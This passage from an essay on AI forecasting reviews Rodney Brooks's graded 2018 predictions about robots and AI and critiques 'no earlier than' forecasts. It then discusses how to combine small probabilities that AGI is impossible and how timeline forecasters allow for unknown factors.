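A better approach is to publish a list of dated predictions and then grade all of them. Brooks published such a list on January 1, 2018, covering self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight, and promised to report on it every year until 2050. He predicted that some events would happen by a certain year, that others would happen no earlier than a certain year, and that a few would not happen in his lifetime, which he takes to mean before 2050.

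| Prediction in 2018 | Date given | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Correct, with language models in 2023 |
| A conversational agent that keeps long-term context | In use in 2025 | Too optimistic |
| A robot that carries parcels from a van into a house | In use no earlier than 2028 | Correct, called early |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | Correct, called early |
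| An AI with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | Open |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |
| A robot that understands people as a six-year-old does | Not before 2050 | Open |

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, concluded that his predictions had held up well but overall he had been "a little too optimistic". He had expected that someone would have demonstrated a robot making the last ten yards of a delivery by then, but nobody had. Later that year, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he settled seven more predictions ahead of their dates. That left 19 open, including five dated "not in my lifetime".

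Brooks has been more accurate about robots than many people selling them, and his record supports expecting a long wait for any version of AGI that includes physical work. But a prediction of "no earlier than 2028" counts as correct whether the event comes in 2029, in 2300 or never. A forecaster who made only such predictions could be far too pessimistic and still get a perfect score, as long as nothing arrived before the date given. Probabilities for several dates would be a better test, because a forecaster would lose points for giving a low chance to something that happened.

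Brooks also grades himself, sometimes generously. For example, he counts language models as the next big thing beyond deep learning, even though they are a form of it. He admits that he had no idea in 2018 what the new development would be. The predictions in his table barely cover mathematics, programming or office work, so his good record on robots is weak evidence of when AI will match people at those.

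### Giving impossibility a small probability

A forecaster can reject every argument that AGI is impossible and still think there is a few per cent chance that it is. Suppose they give each of six such arguments a 1% chance of being right, and allow a 3% chance of some obstacle that nobody has described. If these chances are independent, the total chance that AGI is impossible is 1 − 0.99⁶ × 0.97, or about 9%.

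The six arguments probably aren't independent. Several assume that living minds do something no program can, and those all fail if that assumption is wrong. If all six were right or wrong together, the total would be only about 4%. Adding up weak arguments can exaggerate the case for impossibility, much as multiplying ten conditions can exaggerate the case for delay.

Forecasters make a similar allowance when they predict dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) uses a model of when AI will be able to replace a leading company's software engineers. Halstead's results from the model were a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly because of "unknown unknowns". Lifland also moved his forecast later to allow for mistakes in the model. He had done the same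 with an earlier model and thought the adjustment had proved right.

Three months later, new evidence led them both to expect faster progress. Unknown factors can make AI arrive sooner as well as later, so allowing for them should widen a forecast in both directions. But a forecaster who starts with a zero probability that AGI is impossible can only raise it. Some of the 20% chance that panels give to no AGI this century is probably an allowance for unknown factors, and it need not mean that the panelists find Penrose, Dreyfus or anyone else convincing.
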